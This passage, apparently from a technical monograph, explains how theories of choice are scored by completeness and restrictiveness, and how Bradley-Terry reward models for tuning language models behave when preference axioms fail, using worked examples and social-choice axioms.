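The extended surrogate reduced Bradley-Terry's error by 4% to 7% on three data sets and by 1% on the car data set, where the linear context logit did best. De Peuter and colleagues suspect that the car data set had too few examples to train the networks well.

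The models differed much more in the utilities they recovered. In the district study, participants judged which of two voting districts was more compact, and small groups separately ranked six sets of districts. The researchers inferred utilities from the pairwise choices and compared the resulting rankings with the groups' rankings. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 for Bradley-Terry and 0.62 for the surrogate. A model can therefore predict choices almost as well as another and still recover much worse utilities. But six sets of rankings is a small sample, and a Wilcoxon test on six pairs can't produce the reported significance level of 0.001, so the test presumably counted repeated fits to the same rankings as separate evidence.

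The surrogate also learned quickly. In a replay of 75 participants' answers about properties, it predicted their remaining choices better than the Bradley-Terry variants did, from the first question onwards. Its main practical limits are that it needs many example menus for training and that each trained version works for only one menu size.

### Completeness and restrictiveness

An accuracy of 82% means little unless we know how high accuracy could go. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed measuring a theory's *completeness*, the share of the possible improvement over a naive prediction that it achieves:

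completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest possible error)

The lowest possible error is the error of the best possible prediction from the same features. It is usually above zero because people change their answers or disagree with each other. If the highest possible accuracy in the second kidney study is 93% and the naive prediction is a coin toss, completeness is 0.40/0.43 = 0.93 for the axiom-based model and 0.39/0.43 = 0.91 for logistic regression.

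A theory's completeness, the share of the possible improvement over a naive prediction that it achieves, depends heavily on which naive prediction is used. If the unconstrained network's 84.81% is taken as the best possible accuracy for gambles, prospect theory achieves 93% of the possible improvement over a coin toss but only 27% over expected utility. Fudenberg and colleagues add that completeness also depends on the features and the data set, so a theory can score well on one collection of lotteries and badly on another.

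High completeness is not impressive if a theory could have fitted any data. Complementarity alone is perfectly complete for any data that do not depend on the order in which options are presented, because some choice probabilities that satisfy it will match the data. The economist Reinhard Selten measured how much a theory excludes by the fraction of possible data sets that it can explain exactly. With three options, rankings can explain six of the eight possible patterns of pairwise majorities. With five options, they can explain only 120 of 1,024.

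In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) also count near misses. They fit the theory to artificial data generated from a broad class of conceivable behaviour. The theory's *restrictiveness* is the share of the naive prediction's error that remains. In the running example, let every value of p(A,C) from 0 to 1 be equally likely, and let the naive prediction be 0.5. Complementarity can match every value, so its restrictiveness is 0. Random utility requires p(A,C) to be at least 0.5, so it can match every value in the upper half. For values in the lower half, it can do no better than the naive prediction, so its restrictiveness is 0.5.

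A good theory scores highly on both measures. Adding a free parameter can only improve a theory's fit and can only make it less restrictive, so an analyst has to judge whether the better fit is worth the lost restrictiveness. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes this trade-off as a frontier of theories that no other theory beats on both measures. In the first kidney study, moving from linear utility to monotone curves with a conditioning feature raises the number of unknowns from 4 to 20 and leaves accuracy at 0.90, so on these measures alone an analyst would keep linear utility.

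Completeness scores a theory by its best-fitting version, however many bad versions it allows. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes scoring a theory by the whole distribution of its predictions instead, so that many poor predictions lower the score. This would be a harder test for models that leave the link and the curves open, unless the analyst could say in advance which links and curves were likely. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) extends restrictiveness to language models by running the same prediction procedure on artificial data, so that they can be compared with economic theories on a common scale.

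## Reward models trained on human comparisons

To tune a language model, developers commonly ask people to compare two responses to the same prompt. They use the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a *reward model*, a network that scores each response, to these comparisons. They then adjust the language model to produce responses with higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

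If people's choices obeyed the product rule, the score would be a utility. The experiments with similar options and gambles give little reason to expect that, so we need to know what the fit produces when the axioms fail. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning, warns against treating the raw score as an absolute utility. The warning applies even when the axioms hold, because only differences between responses to the same prompt affect the fit. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt changes none of the model's predictions. A poem that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily a better response than tax advice that scores 2, since the two answer different prompts.

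### Drawing winners and losers independently

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from records that each contain a prompt, a winner and a loser. For a single prompt, p(a,b) is the share of comparisons between a and b that a won.

Suppose that each record comes from drawing the winner from one distribution and the loser, independently, from another:

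| Response | Probability as winner | Probability as loser | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.92 |

The first response beats the third in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of records, and the third beats the first in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The first therefore wins 0.25/0.29 = 86.2% of their comparisons. Bradley-Terry gives the same figure if we use the last column as the scores. The two figures always match because the odds that a beats b are a's ratio of winner probability to loser probability, divided by b's ratio.

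Pukdee and colleagues also prove a converse. If choice probabilities fit Bradley-Terry, there is a pair of distributions, one for winners and one for losers, that would produce them through independent draws. We can choose any loser distribution that gives every response a nonzero probability, then make each response's winner probability proportional to its loser probability times its strength.

The formula can therefore fit perfectly even when nobody has expressed a preference. Some developers create comparisons by taking winners from a strong language model and losers from a weak one. If they draw the two independently, a response's score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the strong model is to write it than the weak one. If the strong model uses more headings than the weak one, headings will raise the score. Changing the weak model also changes the scores. If the loser probabilities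 in the example are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the scores become −0.18, 0 and 0.69, which reverses the order.

To diagnose a poor fit, Pukdee and colleagues suggest checking whether winners and losers are independent. They are wary, for example, of data in which someone made each winner by editing the loser. But a failed check is weak evidence against the Bradley-Terry formula. If the developer only compares good responses with good ones and bad with bad, winners and losers will be far from independent even when annotators follow the formula exactly.

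Edited pairs alone can't refute the formula either. If each response appears in only one pair, we can choose the two scores to match any choice probability strictly between 0 and 1. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) note in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that this is typical, with N responses in N/2 comparisons. Such data contain no triples for testing the product rule. The network restricts the fit because it has to predict every score from the features of the prompt and the response.

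### The closest Bradley-Terry model

When the formula fails, the fit is the closest Bradley-Terry model in a specific sense. If the true probability is p and the model predicts q, the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* is

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This divergence is the average log-likelihood the model loses per comparison by predicting q instead of p, and it is zero only if q = p. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the usual training loss equals a constant plus the average divergence over all pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data.

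In the majority cycle from Condorcet's paradox, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 2/3. If the data include all three pairs equally often, each option wins half of its comparisons. The best fit reproduces these totals, so it gives all three options the same score and predicts 1/2 for every pair. The divergence is (2/3) ln(4/3) + (1/3) ln(2/3), or about 0.057 nats per comparison (a nat is the unit of log-likelihood with natural logarithms).

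The training loss is then ln 2, or 0.693, the same as if everyone chose by tossing a coin. Whichever option we offer, two thirds of people would rather have one particular alternative, yet the equal scores suggest that they don't care which option they get. A model that allows cycles can easily detect this preference. After 100 comparisons, the log-likelihood gap averages 5.7 nats, which makes the data about 290 times more likely under the true probabilities than under the fit.

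Because frequent pairs count for more, the developer's choice of comparisons can decide which option gets the highest score. Suppose the inattentive tallier chooses A over B with probability 0.7, B over C with 0.8 and C over A with 0.6. When the data include all pairs equally often, A and B tie for first place. If we leave out one pair, Bradley-Terry fits the other two exactly, but the ranking depends on which pair is missing:

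| Pair left out | Ranking by score |
|---|---|
| A and C | A, B, C |
| A and B | B, C, A |
| B and C | C, A, B |

In a related criticism, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) argues that a reward model depends on which language model wrote the responses, so developers have to retrain it as the language model changes. With unlimited data, this is a problem only if the formula fails or the network cannot represent the true scores. Otherwise the divergence can be zero for every pair at once, so how the pairs are weighted makes no difference.

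Pukdee and colleagues checked their account in a simulation with 16 items. They started with choice probabilities that fit a Bradley-Terry model, then altered them so that no Bradley-Terry model fit exactly but the closest one stayed the same. With 131,072 comparisons, training recovered that model's scores about equally well from the original and altered data. But the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points on the altered data and 2.8 on the original.

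They also trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public data sets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, one of the four. The model trained on UltraFeedback was 82% accurate, and the others were between 74% and 78% accurate. The two least accurate models were trained on data sets that emphasise safety, and the comparisons in those data sets poorly covered the ways the test responses differed. Another reward model labelled the test pairs, so these figures measure agreement with that model and not directly with people.

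### Keeping only the order

Sun and colleagues argue that a developer who only wants to pick the best of several responses doesn't need accurate probabilities. The score only has to rank responses in the true order, a property they call *order consistency*, because every score that does this puts the same response first.

Sun and colleagues still assume that each response has a true score and that annotators follow a utility-difference model with an unknown link. Kallus estimates such a link along with the utility, but Sun and colleagues do not. They split each comparison into two separate examples, the winning response and the losing one, and train an ordinary classifier to tell winners from losers. A response's score is the classifier's log-odds that the response is a winner.

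In effect, the classifier estimates how often a response beats its usual opponents, so the method works only if responses face similar opponents. Suppose p(A,B) = 0.7 and p(B,C) = 0.8, and the data contain nine comparisons of B with C for every one of A with B. A wins 70% of its comparisons, but B wins 75% because it mostly faces C. The classifier therefore ranks B above A, while Bradley-Terry correctly ranks A above B.

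The order of the scores is also not enough for the usual kind of tuning, which trades the score off against a penalty for departing from the original model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the standard solution, in which the tuned model produces each response with probability proportional to its original probability times e^(score/β), where β is the weight on the penalty. If β is 1 and three responses start out equally likely, scores of 2, 1 and 0 lead to probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Scores of 2, 1.9 and 0 have the same order but lead to 49%, 44% and 7%.

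Sun and colleagues compared the two methods in over 12,000 training runs, using existing reward models as simulated annotators. They used each trained model to choose the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally did better, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The simulated annotators had a true score for each response, and their mistakes followed the logistic curve, so their choices fitted Bradley-Terry exactly. The classifiers' advantage must therefore come from handling noisy data better, and the experiment did not test what happens when people's choices violate the axioms.

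Comparing responses to different prompts also improved the reward models, especially when responses to the same prompt were very similar. These comparisons give information about the constant in each prompt's rewards, which is otherwise arbitrary. But the annotators were simulated, and they didn't have the difficulty a person may have in judging whether a poem answers one request better than tax advice answers another.

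### Dropping the single score

Munos and colleagues replace the score with a *general preference function*, a network that takes a prompt and two responses and predicts p(a,b) directly. They keep only the complementarity axiom, so the function can represent the cycle with probabilities of 2/3.

When preferences form a cycle, there may be no best response. An alternative is to look for a *policy*, a rule for choosing responses at random, that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy always exists when the set of responses is finite. It is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each submit a response and the preferred one wins. In a cycle of three responses where each loses to the next two thirds of the time, the equilibrium is to give each response a third of the time. This mixture wins exactly half the time against any single response.

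To show why this might be better than maximising a score, they consider a population of three groups whose combined preferences form almost the same cycle. If the groups are 32.3%, 33.8% and 33.8% of the population, a reward model gives one response a very slightly higher score, and a policy that maximises the score always produces that response. If the first group becomes slightly larger than the other two, the policy switches entirely to another response. In both cases, the equilibrium gives each response a probability close to a third. This contrast depends on maximising the score without a penalty, because with one, nearly equal scores would barely change the language model.

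As with other methods that learn directly from pairs, any transitivity has to come from the data. Ranking 500 responses by comparing every pair also takes 124,750 evaluations of the function, whereas a reward model needs 500. Munos and colleagues avoid this during training by comparing each new response with one from a blend of the current and original models. Because an equilibrium can be a mixture, two people who ask the same question may get different answers by chance.

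In their experiment on summarising text, a large language model judge preferred the best version of their method to a standard reward-model baseline 59.8% of the time. They caution that the experiment wasn't meant to show superiority, since the two methods relied on different trained models. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) credits the equilibrium approach with optimal theoretical guarantees for the population's welfare.

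Two models from 2026 keep some of the structure of a score while allowing cycles. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* splits the log-odds for each pair into a difference between scores and a cyclic part. For the cycle in which each option beats the next with probability 2/3, the scores are equal and the cyclic part is ln 2 for every pair, so an analyst can see that people have strong preferences that no ranking captures.

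*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead gives each response a probability distribution over ratings, and the response that draws the higher rating wins. This can also produce cycles. Suppose one response is equally likely to get 2, 4 or 9, another 1, 6 or 8, and a third 3, 5 or 7. The first then beats the second in five of the nine combinations, the second beats the third in five, and the third beats the first in five. The network still evaluates each response separately, which keeps the compute needed for comparisons low. The paper reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models, but on one of its four benchmarks a Bradley-Terry model scored 68.3 and the best version of the new model scored 65.3. The compared models were also built on different language models, so the results don't isolate the effect of replacing a single score with a distribution.

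### Axioms for the fitting procedure

Complementarity, transitivity and the choice axiom are claims about people. Social choice theory, which studies voting rules, also has axioms for procedures that combine many people's preferences. Researchers have applied two of these to reward models:

- *Pareto optimality*: if everyone prefers a to b, then a gets the higher score.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if the majority preferences form a ranking, the scores follow it.

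If the population's choices fit Bradley-Terry and the model can represent the true scores, both conditions on the procedure hold once there is enough data, because the option in a pair that people choose more than half the time has the higher score. When the axioms about people fail, checking these conditions shows which mistakes the procedure can make.

Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia studied the case in which every option has its own unrestricted score. They proved that the Bradley-Terry fit satisfies Pareto optimality but not pairwise majority consistency, as *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge et al., 2024) recounts. Both results are easy to see when the data include every pair equally often, because the scores then rank options by their total wins, a voting rule called the *Borda count*. If everyone ranks a above b, then a beats b every time and does at least as well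 as b against every other option, so a has more wins.

For the second result, suppose that three of five annotators rank the options A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. Majorities prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, so the majority ranking is A, B, C. When each annotator compares every pair once, A wins six comparisons and B wins seven, and the fitted model ranks B first.

Ge and colleagues show that even Pareto optimality can fail when the score must be a weighted sum of features. For example, suppose 80% of annotators prefer longer responses, 20% prefer shorter ones, and everyone chooses the more accurate of two equally long responses.

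| Response | Words | Accuracy (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 200 | 0 |
| 3 | 600 | 50 |
| 4 | 600 | 51 |

Everyone prefers response 4 to response 3. If the data include every pair equally often, the best linear fit adds 0.64 to the score per 100 words and subtracts 0.029 per point of accuracy, so response 4 gets a lower score than response 3. For two responses of equal length with accuracies of 0 and 100, the model predicts that about 95% of annotators would choose the inaccurate one, though none would.

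This happens because the annotators' choices depend on which response is longer, but not on how much longer. A weight on length alone would make an extra 400 words count four times as much as an extra 100. To bring the predictions closer to 80%, the fit has to use accuracy, the only other feature, to lower the scores of the long responses. The single comparison in which accuracy mattered has too little influence to prevent this, because its two responses differ by only one point.

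Changing the link function would not remove the problem. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the theorem covers every linear fit that minimises a strictly convex loss under a mild extra condition, and the probit model is one such fit. Giving each response its own score would restore Pareto optimality, but such a model can't score a new response.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, ask whether richer reward models or different comparison data could restore Pareto optimality. They treat each principle that a developer wants a model to follow, such as being helpful or avoiding toxic language, as a voter. When Pareto optimality is violated, a response can score higher than another that is both more helpful and less toxic. They recommend designing the set of comparisons to prevent this while keeping the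 usual training method. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) imposes the axioms more directly, on a linear reward, and studies the drawbacks of doing so.
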